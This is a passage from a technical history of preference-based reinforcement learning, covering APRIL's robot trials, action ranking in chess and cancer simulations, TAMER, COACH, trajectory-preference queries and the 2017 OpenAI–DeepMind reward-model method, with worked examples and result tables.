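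The grid experiments also used a simulated expert with a known tendency to err, and the researchers varied how error-prone the learning algorithm assumed it to be. Unexpectedly, the same expert made more mistakes when the algorithm assumed it was less reliable. An algorithm that assumes many errors learns slowly from the expert's answers and keeps showing poor runs, which are hard to tell apart. If it assumes that a competent expert makes few errors, it soon shows runs with clearer differences. The simulated errors followed the same model that the algorithm used, so the finding may not carry over fully to people.

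### Trials on the e-puck robot

Real people gave the answers in trials with the e-puck, a small wheeled robot. As a first step towards docking, it had to approach a second robot that stood still with its lights on. The researchers divided what the e-puck's camera could see into 16 states, one for each combination of five distances and three directions, plus one for no target in sight. They also defined five actions, such as moving forward for three time steps. A policy assigned one action to each state, so there were about 150 billion possible policies. The researchers also gave the robot a table of how likely each action was to lead from one state to another, so it did not have to search through the policies by trial and error.

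After each run of 80 time steps, the expert triggered the robot's front sensors if the run was better than the best so far, or the rear sensors if it was worse. Akrour and colleagues let the expert trigger the side sensors if the run was neither better nor worse, because some pairs of runs were equally unsuitable. The expert then carried the robot back to its starting point.

In all five trials, the robot reached its goal after five comparisons. In one trial, the expert's third answer favoured a run that had spent much less time at the goal. This raised the weight for having no target in sight above all the others, and the robot went astray, but it recovered one comparison later. In *Interactive Robot Education*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag note that the experts were the researchers themselves. The trials therefore show that a robot can learn an easy task from fallible human answers, but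 not how well it would learn from someone unfamiliar with the method.

The system from *On-board Robot Interactive Training* did worse on a harder task, a simulated grid of 25 squares, where it reached the target in only 75 per cent of repetitions after 60 answers. Akrour and colleagues suspected that it was considering too few possible sets of weights. They also noted that the simulated expert preferred runs that arrived early over runs that stayed at the target, which may have led the system to keep exploring.

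### The limits of the approach

In all these methods, the return is a weighted sum of features, which restricts what an expert can teach. For example, an expert cannot teach a robot to prefer dividing its time equally between two rooms over staying in just one. The score for an equal division is always the average of the scores for staying in each room, so it can never be higher than both. The time spent in each state also doesn't depend on the order of visits, so the system cannot distinguish a robot that picks up a part and then delivers it from one that visits the same states in reverse.

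Christiano and colleagues described the features in the 2012 and 2014 papers as hand-coded. That fits the nine cartpole features, but APRIL built its sensori-motor states automatically from the robot's log. The drawback of this method is that the number of states grows exponentially with the complexity of the sensor data. The tasks were also small. Christiano and colleagues counted at most four degrees of freedom in the continuous tasks, whereas their own simulated robots had dozens.

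The expert also had to judge whole runs, and a run on the bicycle could last 30,000 time steps. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* had already suggested that an expert may like or dislike only a fragment of a run. Akrour and colleagues acknowledged that long demonstrations make errors more likely. They proposed that a future system might ask the expert, "what is it that you don't like, my dancing or my running?"

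Finally, the expert had to stay throughout the training, because each new demonstration depended on the previous answer. This was practical only because the methods needed so few answers. Akrour later estimated that methods based on deep neural networks need at least 500, orders of magnitude more than the earlier active-learning methods.

Akrour defended a doctoral thesis on this work, *Robust Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2014), before a committee that included Paolo Viappiani, whose selection criterion APRIL had adapted. Johannes Fürnkranz of Darmstadt, where Akrour later worked, was one of the thesis's two reviewers. Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier had developed another form of preference-based reinforcement learning, which ranks the actions in a given state instead of whole runs.

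## Preferences between actions at Marburg, Darmstadt and Paderborn

Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues (2011) introduced action ranking in *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, which they presented in Athens at ECML PKDD, the European machine learning conference. The French team presented its 2011 method at the same conference. Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues (2014), who included Weiwei Cheng and Hüllermeier, wrote in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* that the two groups came up with preference-based reinforcement learning "simultaneously and independently".

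Cheng and Hüllermeier worked at Marburg University, while Fürnkranz and Sang-Hyeun Park worked at the Technical University of Darmstadt. Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier had edited *Preference Learning* (2010), a book on training models to predict preferences. They wanted to extend reinforcement learning so that it could use advice such as "in this situation, that action would have been better".

### Annotated chess games

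Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues explained the idea with chess in the longer journal version, *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2012). Experts who annotate published games mark moves with symbols that run from "??" for a blunder to "!!" for an excellent move. In the paper's example, the annotator marked Black's 13th move, a queen move, as bad ("?"). The annotator rated one alternative, a pawn move, as only dubious ("?!") and another, a knight capture, as a blunder ("??"). The symbols therefore rank the pawn move first, the queen move second and the capture last, but they do not show how much each move changes the chance of winning. Earlier chess programs that used reinforcement learning had trained only on games against themselves, without such annotations.

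Ranking actions is a compromise between two older approaches. Some algorithms estimate a numerical value for every action, which is more information than an agent needs to choose well. Others predict only the best action, without indicating which other actions might be worth trying.

In this paper, Fürnkranz and colleagues' algorithm obtained its comparisons by simulating what happened after each action. They did not train it on annotated games, which came from a fixed collection. They also noted that playing a position out with an imperfect policy is a much less reliable guide in chess than in Go.

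### Preference-based policy iteration

The algorithm starts with a random policy and repeats five steps.

1. Choose states. It takes a sample of situations, such as different angles and speeds of a pole on a cart.
2. Roll out each action. In each state, a simulator tries every action in turn and follows the current policy afterwards. It does this many times, because chance affects the outcome.
3. Compare the outcomes. If one action does significantly better than another, the pair becomes a training example.
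4. Train a label ranker. This model takes a state and puts all the available actions in order.
5. Follow the top-ranked action. This rule is the new policy.

The label ranker has a separate small model for every pair of actions, and each model divides one vote between its two actions. Suppose a cart can push left, push right or do nothing. The first model gives left 0.8 and nothing 0.2, the second gives left 0.6 and right 0.4, and the third gives right 0.7 and nothing 0.3. The totals are 1.4 for left, 1.1 for right and 0.5 for nothing, so the cart pushes left.

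The method adapts approximate policy iteration, which Michail Lagoudakis and Ronald Parr published in 2003. Their version learns from a state only if one action is significantly better than all the others. If two actions are equally good and both are clearly better than a third, it discards the state. The preference-based version keeps both comparisons with the third action.

The first case study measured how much this helped. It used the mountain car and an inverted pendulum, which the policy had to keep upright for more than 1,000 steps. The researchers divided the same range of forces into 3, 5, 9 or 17 actions, since a single winner becomes less likely as the actions become more alike. They ran each task 750 times with varying settings. Fürnkranz and colleagues reported the average share of sampled states that gave each method something to learn from:

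| Task | Actions | Usable states if one action must beat all others | Usable states with pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3 | 59% | 74% |
| Pendulum | 5 | 40% | 76% |
| Pendulum | 9 | 27% | 78% |
| Mountain car | 3 | 32% | 45% |
| Mountain car | 5 | 23% | 51% |
| Mountain car | 9 | 15% | 54% |

As the number of actions grew, the older method produced fewer successful policies, while the preference-based method's success rate stayed about the same. In a control version that trained the label ranker only on states with a clear winner, the success rate fell as it had with the older method. The advantage therefore came from the extra comparisons, not the ranker.

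The researchers also tried comparing only two random actions in each state. This worked but wasted simulation time. Ten sets of roll-outs can give 20 comparisons when used to test all five actions in two states, but at most five when used to test two actions in each of five states.

A program made all these comparisons from ordinary numerical rewards, so the case study does not test learning from people. It shows that learning from comparisons can use simulated experience more efficiently.

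### A treatment without a numerical reward

The second case study used the cancer simulation that Akrour and colleagues later adapted for APRIL. Each month the policy chooses one of four doses, and both tumour size and toxicity increase the risk of death. Zhao and colleagues published the simulation in 2009 and trained a policy with a reward function that needed four thresholds and eight scores. They noticed that these numbers strongly influenced the results. A patient's death counted as −60. In the version that Busa-Fekete and colleagues printed, a month without a tumour earned 15, so four such months offset one death.

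Cheng and colleagues replaced the scores with three rules. A treatment the patient survives is better than one the patient does not survive. If the patient dies under both, the treatments are incomparable. If the patient survives both, one treatment is better only if it is at least as good on both the highest toxicity and the final tumour size, and better on one of them. APRIL's simulated expert added the two measures together, which again assumed a fixed trade-off between them.

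Incomparable outcomes make it harder to say which policy is better, because there are no returns to average. Fürnkranz and colleagues adopted stochastic dominance, a test that compares, for every possible outcome, how likely each policy is to do at least that well. The following table applies their example probabilities to four treatment outcomes.

| Outcome | Chance under policy 1 | Chance under policy 2 | At least as good under policy 1 | At least as good under policy 2 |
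|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low toxicity, small tumour | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Low toxicity, large tumour | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| High toxicity, small tumour | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| High toxicity, large tumour | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |

Policy 1 is never behind in the last two columns, so it dominates policy 2. If each policy were ahead in one of the middle rows, neither would dominate, and both could be optimal.

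Fürnkranz and colleagues simulated six months of treatment for 1,000 patients. In each state, the algorithm compared every pair of doses using ten pairs of simulated treatments, and it recorded a preference only if one dose won significantly more often. On 200 new patients, no random mixture of the four constant-dose policies could beat the learned policy on both toxicity and tumour size, but such a mixture could beat choosing doses at random. The researchers also ranked the policies by the patients' risk of death, and the learned policy did significantly better than the constant and random ones.

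### Racing whole policies

Busa-Fekete and colleagues still allowed outcomes to be incomparable but compared whole policies. They used an evolution strategy, a search method that creates random variations of its best candidates, keeps the best of these and repeats. This method needs only the order of the candidates, so comparisons can replace numerical returns. In the cancer experiment, it created seven candidates per round and kept three.

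A racing algorithm decides how often to run each candidate before choosing. It compares every run of one policy with every run of another and counts an incomparable pair as half a win. One policy beats another if its true share of wins is above one half. After n runs of each, the algorithm allows an error of

√(ln(2K²N/δ) / (2n))

either side of the observed share, where K is the number of candidates, N the maximum number of runs per candidate and δ the accepted chance of a mistake. As in Interleaved Filter, a result is conclusive once the whole interval lies above or below one half. It ranks the policies by how many others they beat, as in the definition of a Copeland winner, because the preferences may form cycles. If no two policies are exactly equal and N is large enough, it finds the right group with probability at least 1 − δ.

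With seven candidates, a limit of 100 runs and δ = 0.2, the allowance after 100 runs is 0.23, so a policy must win more than 73 per cent of its comparisons before the algorithm can rank it as the better one. Busa-Fekete and colleagues narrowed the interval somewhat in practice, but 100 runs of each policy still require 10,000 comparisons for a single pair, which a program can make but a person could not. The researchers acknowledged that comparisons from a human expert might be costly, and suggested training a model to answer some of them, which is also the purpose of a reward model in RLHF.

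The cancer experiments by Busa-Fekete and colleagues give the best evidence in this line of work against using an arbitrary numerical reward. In a version of the simulation with a lower risk of death, both preference-based methods kept more patients alive than any other method, including two that trained on the reward. Yet the preference-based methods earned no more reward than constant or random doses did. Busa-Fekete and colleagues concluded that the reward did not truly express the objective. However, the comparison rules gave survival absolute priority, so the high survival rate is partly what the methods were set up to achieve.

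### From action rankings to learned rewards at Darmstadt

Another Darmstadt group, working with the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, trained a robot to grasp objects, a task without a reliable measure of success. In *Active Reward Learning* (Daniel, Viering and colleagues, 2014), the robot asked an expert about only some of its attempts and learned a reward function from the answers, while a conventional algorithm improved its policy. The robot chose which attempts to ask about based on the policy's progress. The learned reward function also worked on a similar task.

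*Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function* (Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues, 2015) described the system in more detail. The expert gave ratings, and the reward model was a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The researchers compared several rules for choosing the next query and added their own, expected policy divergence, which is based on how much an answer would change the policy. They tested this rule on a real robot that had to swing up a pendulum. The system contained all the main steps of RLHF, except that it used ratings instead of comparisons.

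Fürnkranz's group also turned to learned rewards. The method in *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann, 2016) repeatedly estimates the expert's utility function, improves the policy, produces new trajectories and requests a new preference. The utility is a weighted sum of features, as in the French work. One version finds the weights with a formula that includes the same logistic curve as the Bradley–Terry model. A simpler version penalises a violated preference twice as heavily as it rewards one satisfied by the same margin. It took less than 0.1 seconds to compute, against 80 to 150 seconds for the first, and usually performed about as well.

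"Model-free" means that the algorithm does not need to know or estimate how actions change the environment. It also limits the size of each policy update by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Within this limit, the update multiplies an action's old probability by a factor proportional to

exp(Q / η)

where Q is the action's expected return and η is a number that the algorithm calculates from the limit. Suppose two actions each have a probability of 0.5 and expected returns of 1 and −1. If η is 1, the better action's probability rises to 0.88. If a tighter limit makes η equal to 5, it rises only to 0.60. The policy then still tries both actions, which gives the expert different trajectories to compare. This limit applies to each step away from the previous policy, whereas the KL penalty in InstructGPT measures the total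 distance from a fixed starting model.

Wirth and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks, and a program again supplied the preferences. In the acrobot task, a two-part arm must swing its end above a certain height. After 15 rounds with about one preference each, the median return was −211.3, compared with −385.2 for an earlier Darmstadt method that ranked actions. On a small grid, the new method also outperformed the 2014 algorithm by Akrour and colleagues. The program made no mistakes in its preferences, and the researchers left noisy preferences to future work.

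### One field and three kinds of learning

By then the groups had formed a research community. ECML PKDD 2013 held a workshop called "Reinforcement Learning from Generalized Feedback: Beyond Numeric Rewards", which included an early version of the racing paper and a preliminary survey by Wirth and Fürnkranz, *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2013). In the survey, they wrote that it was still unclear how preference learning related to other reinforcement learning. Hüllermeier later moved from Marburg to Paderborn and then to Munich. Christian Wirth completed his thesis, *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, at Darmstadt in 2017, with Fürnkranz and Gerhard Neumann as referees.

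Akrour, by then at Darmstadt, joined Wirth, Neumann and Fürnkranz in writing a full survey. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth et al., 2017) divided the algorithms by what they learn from the preferences.

| What the algorithm learns | How it obtains a policy | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A policy | Searches directly for policies that fit the preferences | Wilson and colleagues (2012), Busa-Fekete and colleagues (2014) |
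| A preference model | Predicts which action is better in each state and takes the winner | Fürnkranz and colleagues (2012) |
| A utility function | Gives behaviour a score and looks for a policy that maximises it | Akrour and colleagues (2011, 2012, 2014), Wirth and colleagues (2016), Christiano and colleagues (2017) |

Of the 15 entries in the survey's overview of algorithms, 11 learn a utility function. A reward model is one such function, so the survey groups the OpenAI–DeepMind method with the French work and Darmstadt's later work, separately from action ranking.

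The survey also compared what different kinds of preference require of people. An expert judging a single action has to foresee its long-term consequences. Judging a whole trajectory is easier because the expert can see the outcome, but the algorithm must then work out which actions led to it. A learned reward function does this by dividing the credit among the steps.

### Why the companies took the other branch

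Christiano and colleagues, who followed Akrour's approach, needed a method that could learn from few human judgements, and action ranking was poorly suited to this. The cancer experiment needed 60 comparisons for each state to cover the six pairs of its four possible doses. These comparisons also assume that the current policy will choose all later actions, so the algorithm has to roll out the actions and compare them again when the policy changes. A reward model can keep learning from old comparisons of clips.

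Action ranking also required a simulator that could start from any chosen state, which Fürnkranz and colleagues called a strong prerequisite. They hoped to remove this requirement with a preference-based version of Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, but lacked an equivalent of the Bellman equation. This equation relates a state's value to the reward received there and the value of the next state, which lets information pass between states. With a learned reward, the equation applies as usual, and Christiano and colleagues could use existing algorithms for deep neural networks.

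The number of actions was a further obstacle, though not a fundamental one. Training a separate model for every pair of actions takes 136 models for 17 actions, but about 1.25 billion for a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments. Fürnkranz and colleagues advised against using their label ranker for very large sets of actions, but other rankers could have replaced it.

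The 2016 Darmstadt method avoided most of these problems and closely resembles the 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues. The resemblance is weak evidence that the later method drew on the Darmstadt one, because Wirth and colleagues based their way of learning the utility function on Akrour's work, which Christiano and colleagues also knew. Direct preference optimization (DPO) brought training without a reward model to language models in 2023, but it learns from comparisons of whole answers, not single actions.

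## Human trainers and trajectory queries in American universities

In the French trials, the expert judged each run only after the robot had finished it. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, at the University of Texas at Austin, wanted people to train an agent while it was acting, much as an owner praises or scolds a dog. *TAMER* (2008) introduced their framework, whose name stands for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement", and *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009) extended it to faster tasks.

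### Praise and blame at the keyboard

Knox and Stone's main test was the computer game Tetris, in which the player stacks falling pieces and clears a line by filling a whole row. While one piece was falling, the trainer could judge where the agent had put the previous one. They told trainers to press "p" for praise and "n" for blame, and to press several times for stronger feedback. Trainers could also give no feedback on a move.

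The agent learns to predict what feedback the trainer would give to any possible move. In Tetris, the prediction is a weighted sum of features that describe how the move changes the board. After each judgement, the algorithm adjusts the weights:

error = feedback given − feedback predicted

new weights = old weights + step size × error × features

Suppose each press counts as 1 and the model predicted 1 for a move. If the trainer presses "p" three times, the error is 2, so the predictions for similar moves rise. If the trainer presses nothing, the weights stay the same, because the trainer may have looked away or be satisfied.

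The agent always makes the move with the highest predicted feedback. It does not add up the feedback it expects later, because Knox and Stone assumed that the trainer had already taken a move's long-term consequences into account. For this reason they wrote that TAMER should not be seen as a reinforcement learning algorithm. The agent also needs no separate rule for exploration, because repeated blame lowers the prediction for a bad move until another move has a higher one, and the agent then tries that move.

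In the mountain car problem, the agent acts about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to judge each action. TAMER therefore divides the credit for a key press among recent actions, according to how likely it is that the trainer meant each one. Knox and Stone assumed that nobody responds in less than 0.2 seconds, and for the mountain car they treated all delays from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds as equally likely. If the key press comes just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, the one before it gets 25 per cent, and the two before that get 37.5 per cent each.

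### What the Tetris trainers achieved

Nine people trained Tetris agents, and at least a quarter of them could not program. After two practice runs each, their agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines in the third game of the third run. Knox and Stone compared this with published results for agents that learned without a trainer:

| Method | Lines in game 3 | Lines at its peak | Games needed to reach the peak |
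|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy search | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

TAMER learned far faster than the other methods, but the genetic algorithm eventually cleared almost 9,000 times as many lines. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the agent further. Knox and Stone suggested using human feedback early in training and a coded reward for fine-tuning, and pursued this combination in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (2010).

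The mountain car results were less dramatic. Nineteen people trained agents, which did better than a well-tuned conventional algorithm for the first five attempts and about as well afterwards. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

### Feedback that depends on past behaviour

Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves, and so praise the same move less later. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested whether feedback depends on what the agent usually does. The researchers came from Brown, North Carolina State and Washington State universities and the company Cogitai.

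In one experiment, people online were asked to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing some green squares. In the first two rounds, the dog crossed the green squares, took a detour around them or took the shortest permitted route, depending on the group. In the third round, every dog took the detour. Participants rated each step from −50 to 50, with labels including a mild electric shock at the low end and treats at the high end.

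MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that such feedback resembles the advantage function:

advantage of an action = expected return after the action − expected return of the current policy

Suppose the three routes are worth 0, 6 and 10. The table shows the advantage of the detour next to the average rating people gave its first step.

| Dog's earlier route | Value of that route | Advantage of the detour | Average human rating |
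|---|---|---|---|
| Across the green squares | 0 | +6 | +9.8 |
| Detour | 6 | 0 | −18.3 |
| Shortest permitted route | 10 | −4 | −10.8 |

People praised the step if the dog's behaviour had improved and punished it otherwise, so their feedback depended on the dog's earlier behaviour. But the advantage function is zero for unchanged behaviour, which people rated clearly negatively. Their ratings of unchanged and worsened behaviour also did not differ significantly. The advantage function therefore predicts the sign of feedback after an improvement better than its exact size.

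### How COACH handles fading praise

MacGlashan and colleagues built their algorithm, Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH), on this idea. It has no reward model and uses the feedback to change the policy directly:

change in the policy's parameters = step size × feedback × (gradient of the action's probability / the action's probability)

The gradient is the direction to move the parameters to make the action more likely. Praise moves them in that direction, blame moves them in the opposite direction, and zero feedback leaves them unchanged. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, the updates lead to a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve.

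The advantage of a good action shrinks as an agent takes it more often. If a dog chooses between the detour and the shortest route with equal probability, its average return is 8, so the shortest route has an advantage of 2. When the dog takes the shortest route 90 per cent of the time, the average is 9.6 and the advantage is 0.4. When it always takes that route, the advantage is zero. A trainer who gradually stops praising a learned action is therefore giving the kind of feedback COACH is designed for, and the policy keeps the action.

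TAMER skips the update when the trainer gives no feedback, so silence doesn't make it unlearn a behaviour, but weak praise can. Suppose a robot's model predicts feedback of 4 for staying still and 3.5 for moving forward. The robot stays still, and the trainer presses the praise button once, for a value of 1. The error is −3. With a step size of 0.2, the prediction for staying still falls to 3.4, and the robot starts to move. MacGlashan and colleagues produced this effect on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. They first gave it many rapid rewards for staying still near a ball, and later a single reward for the same behaviour made it drive forward.

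The two algorithms suit different trainers. In a simulated grid with a program as the trainer, TAMER learned slightly faster than COACH when the feedback marked each action as right or wrong regardless of past behaviour. When the feedback was the advantage, COACH did best, and 29 per cent of the TAMER runs failed to improve in 100 attempts.

On the TurtleBot, which chose an action every 33 milliseconds, COACH learned five behaviours in less than two minutes each. TAMER learned only the three simpler ones. The trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately reduced praise as each behaviour improved. The trial therefore does not show how COACH would respond to a trainer unfamiliar with that strategy.

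Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH can choose the wrong action when trainers give other kinds of feedback, because it ignores the discount factor. In their example, going left earns about 4 and then 10, while going right earns 10 at once. With a discount factor of 0.5, left is worth about 9 and right is better, but COACH treats the factor as 1 and chooses left. Their corrected version gives less weight to later steps. They proved that it converges whether the trainer gives ordinary rewards, right-or-wrong judgements or advantages.

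### Two short runs from the same state

Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), at Oregon State University, used comparisons instead of praise and blame in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*. Each query shows an expert two short runs that begin in the same state, and the expert picks the one closer to the desired behaviour. They argued that short runs are easier to judge than the long ones in the French team's 2011 method. On the bicycle task, each run lasted 300 steps, a few seconds of riding, compared with 30,000 steps for a full ride. Starting both runs in the same state gives neither an advantage, but it requires a simulator that can begin from any chosen state.

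The method assumes that the expert has a target policy in mind, which the algorithm never observes. To measure how far apart two runs are, it adds up the differences between their states and actions at each step. A run's distance from the target is its average distance from the runs that the target policy would produce from the same starting state. The chance of each answer is then

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((distance of B − distance of A) / σ)

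where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and σ sets how error-prone the expert is. Wilson and colleagues set σ to 1. If A is 1.5 from the target and B is 2.5, the expert prefers A with probability 0.84. Thurstone's model uses the same curve, with a quality score in place of a distance.

The algorithm uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that each policy is the target after the expert answers. Suppose there are only two candidate policies, both equally likely. The expert would prefer A with probability 0.84 if the first were the target and 0.31 if the second were. If the expert prefers A, the first candidate's probability rises to 0.84 / (0.84 + 0.31) = 0.73. Real policies have too many possible settings to list, so the algorithm draws a large sample of plausible ones and uses the most probable. It has no separate reinforcement learning step because the estimated target is the learned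 policy.

### Choosing the query

Wilson and colleagues proposed two ways to select queries. One, query by disagreement, draws a starting state and two plausible policies, then simulates what each policy would do. If the runs differ by more than a set threshold, the expert compares a pair of them. If not, the algorithm tries another state and two more policies. This spares the expert from comparing runs that look almost the same.

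Expected belief change generates many candidate queries and calculates how much each would alter the probabilities of the policies. In the example above, an answer of A moves the probabilities from 0.5 each to 0.73 and 0.27, a total change of 0.46. An answer of B moves them to 0.19 and 0.81, a total change of 0.63. Weighting these changes by the chance of each answer gives the query a score of 0.53. If A were equally likely under both policies, the answer would change nothing and the query would score zero. Unlike APRIL's criterion, which counted only information that could lead to a better run, this one counts any change in belief about the target.

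The researchers tested both rules against random queries on four standard problems.

| Task | Policy parameters | Benefit of choosing queries |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot, swing up to a handstand | 12 | Slight, since 25 random queries were enough |
| Mountain car | 16 | Large, since matching 50 chosen queries took more than 500 random ones |
| Cart-pole | 12 | Large |
| Bicycle | 100 | Slight |

The figure of 50 for the mountain car is for expected belief change. Random queries did badly on the mountain car and the cart-pole because many parameter settings produce nearly identical behaviour, so the expert often saw two runs that were hard to tell apart. On the bicycle, the researchers started every query close to balance, where even random pairs showed clear differences. Expected belief change did slightly better than query by disagreement on every task except the bicycle, but took about ten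 times as much computation.

A program, not a person, answered all of these queries, using a hand-designed target policy and the same formula that the learning algorithm assumed. Real experts may judge differently. For example, if a car reached the hilltop by an unexpected but faster route, its run would be far from the target and the model would predict that the expert would reject it, though a person might well prefer it.

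### Human time per hour of experience

COACH learns only while a trainer is giving feedback. This is acceptable for a two-minute lesson, in which the TurtleBot makes about 3,600 decisions. But Christiano and colleagues trained their Atari agents for 50 million time steps, or about 926 hours of play at 15 steps per second. A trainer working eight hours a day would need about 116 days to watch one agent learn one game.

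The TurtleBot also learned quickly because MacGlashan and colleagues had designed image features for the ball and the cylinder by hand, whereas an Atari agent had to learn from the pixels what mattered on the screen. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to deep neural networks, with an initial training phase that needs no trainer.

The agent can keep using TAMER's learned model after the trainer leaves, but only to choose the next action. Practice without new feedback does not improve the agent, because neither the model nor the policy changes. According to MacGlashan and colleagues, Knox and Stone later planned several steps ahead with the learned reward, but this required a model of how the environment responds to actions.

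Wilson and colleagues' method takes much less of the expert's time, but it can only find policies that score actions by a weighted sum of hand-made features, such as a pole's angle and speed. A game played from pixels has few such features. The method would also need a new measure of distance, since two screens can differ in many pixels without either player doing better. Christiano and colleagues kept the short clips but trained neural networks on people's answers. Their Atari experiments took about five hours of human judgement per game, or one hour for every 185 hours of play.

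## The 2017 OpenAI–DeepMind method and its results

Christiano and colleagues separated learning the goal from learning the behaviour so that a small amount of human judgement would be enough. Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei worked on the method at OpenAI, and Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg worked on it at DeepMind.

### Three processes at once

The method's four steps run as three simultaneous processes, without waiting for one another. In the first, the agent acts and trains its policy on the predicted reward. The second picks pairs of one- to two-second clips from the agent's latest behaviour and sends them to a person. The third fits the reward model to the answers collected so far. Because the reward keeps changing while the agent learns to maximise it, Christiano and colleagues preferred policy gradient algorithms, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly and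 had worked with changing rewards before. They used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits the size of each policy update, for simulated robots and advantage actor-critic (A2C) for Atari games.

The person can choose the left clip, the right clip, a tie, or "can't tell", and the system discards pairs marked "can't tell". Unlike in Wilson and colleagues' queries, the two clips usually begin in different states, so one agent may start in a much better position than the other. People were instructed to ignore this and pick the clip in which "better things happen". Most of them were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They played each Atari game for five minutes before judging clips from it, and took three to five seconds per comparison on average.

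The method collects more comparisons early in training. In the Atari experiments, the first 500 comparisons used clips of an untrained policy. After that the rate gradually fell, to about half its initial level after 5 million time steps and a tenth after 45 million. The reward model needs to be good from the beginning, but it also needs some new comparisons as the agent reaches new situations.

### From answers to a reward

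For Atari, the reward model's neural network predicts the reward of each time step from the last four frames of the game. A clip has 25 steps, and the sum of their predicted rewards is its score in the Bradley–Terry formula. If the network predicts 0.08 for every step of clip A and 0.04 for every step of clip B, the clips score 2 and 1, and the formula gives a 0.73 chance that a person prefers A. The sum has no discount factor, so an event counts equally at the start and the end of a clip.

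The cross-entropy loss counts a tie as half an answer for each clip, so the loss in this example is half of 0.31 plus half of 1.31, or 0.81. The loss for a tie is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, so training on ties pulls the scores together.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance of a wrong answer shrinks towards zero as the gap between two clips grows. But people occasionally press the wrong key however obvious the answer is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10 per cent of answers were random. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, a follow-up from the same two companies, gave the formula:

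adjusted P = 0.9 × P + 0.05

The adjustment changes the 0.73 only to 0.71, but it matters more when the gap is large. If A's predicted reward is 10 higher than B's and the person picks B, the loss is 10 without the adjustment and 3 with it, so a single mistake affects the network less. Half of random answers are right by chance, so assuming that 10 per cent of answers are random amounts to assuming a 5 per cent error rate in clear cases. Ibarz and colleagues later observed error rates of 5 to 10 per cent.

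A network trained on only a few thousand comparisons can memorise them instead of learning what they have in common. To detect this, the system sets aside 1/e of the data, about 37 per cent, and regularly measures the loss on it. It adjusts a penalty on large network weights to keep this loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

The reward model is an ensemble of three networks. Each trains on its own random sample of the comparisons, in which some comparisons appear several times and others not at all. The system rescales the three predicted rewards to a common range and averages them.

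The system also uses the ensemble to choose queries. It draws ten times as many pairs of clips as it needs, has each network predict the answers, and shows the person the pairs on which the predictions have the highest variance. If the three networks give clip A a 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 chance of being preferred, the variance is 0.06. If all three give 0.5, the variance is zero, because the networks agree that the clips are about equally good. Christiano and colleagues called this method a crude approximation. They would have preferred to estimate how valuable each answer would be, as APRIL did, but left that to future work.

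### Simulated robots

Christiano and colleagues first tested the method on tasks with a known reward function, which they hid from the agent and used to measure its performance. They also removed indirect clues to the reward. For example, many simulations restart when a robot falls over, and an agent can learn from this that falling is bad. They replaced such restarts with a penalty in the hidden reward. In the Atari games, they covered the score with a black rectangle.

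"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" compared three kinds of training. One agent learned from human comparisons of video clips, another from comparisons by a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, and a third directly from the true reward.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, the agent trained on 700 of the program's comparisons performed nearly as well as the agent trained on the true reward, although its training was less stable. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient. The evidence for the human results is weaker because each human-feedback curve shows a single run, while the others average five. On two of the eight tasks, one of the researchers gave the answers because time was short.

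With 1,400 comparisons, the program's feedback led to slightly better results than the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it also credits behaviour that usually comes just before a high reward. They added that differences in reward scale, or a bonus they used to keep the policy's actions varied, could also explain the result. In the reviews published by NIPS (2017), the conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer found the result "highly unexpected" and the first explanation unsatisfying, because the program's answers contained less information than the reward they came from.

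Matthew Rahtz, who independently reproduced parts of the work, made an observation that fits the first explanation. He wrote in the notes to his code, *learning from human preferences*, that the reward model for Pong seemed to give a small reward whenever the agent hit the ball, although the program that generated the comparisons had used only points won and lost. An agent rewarded for every hit gets positive feedback much sooner than one rewarded only for points.

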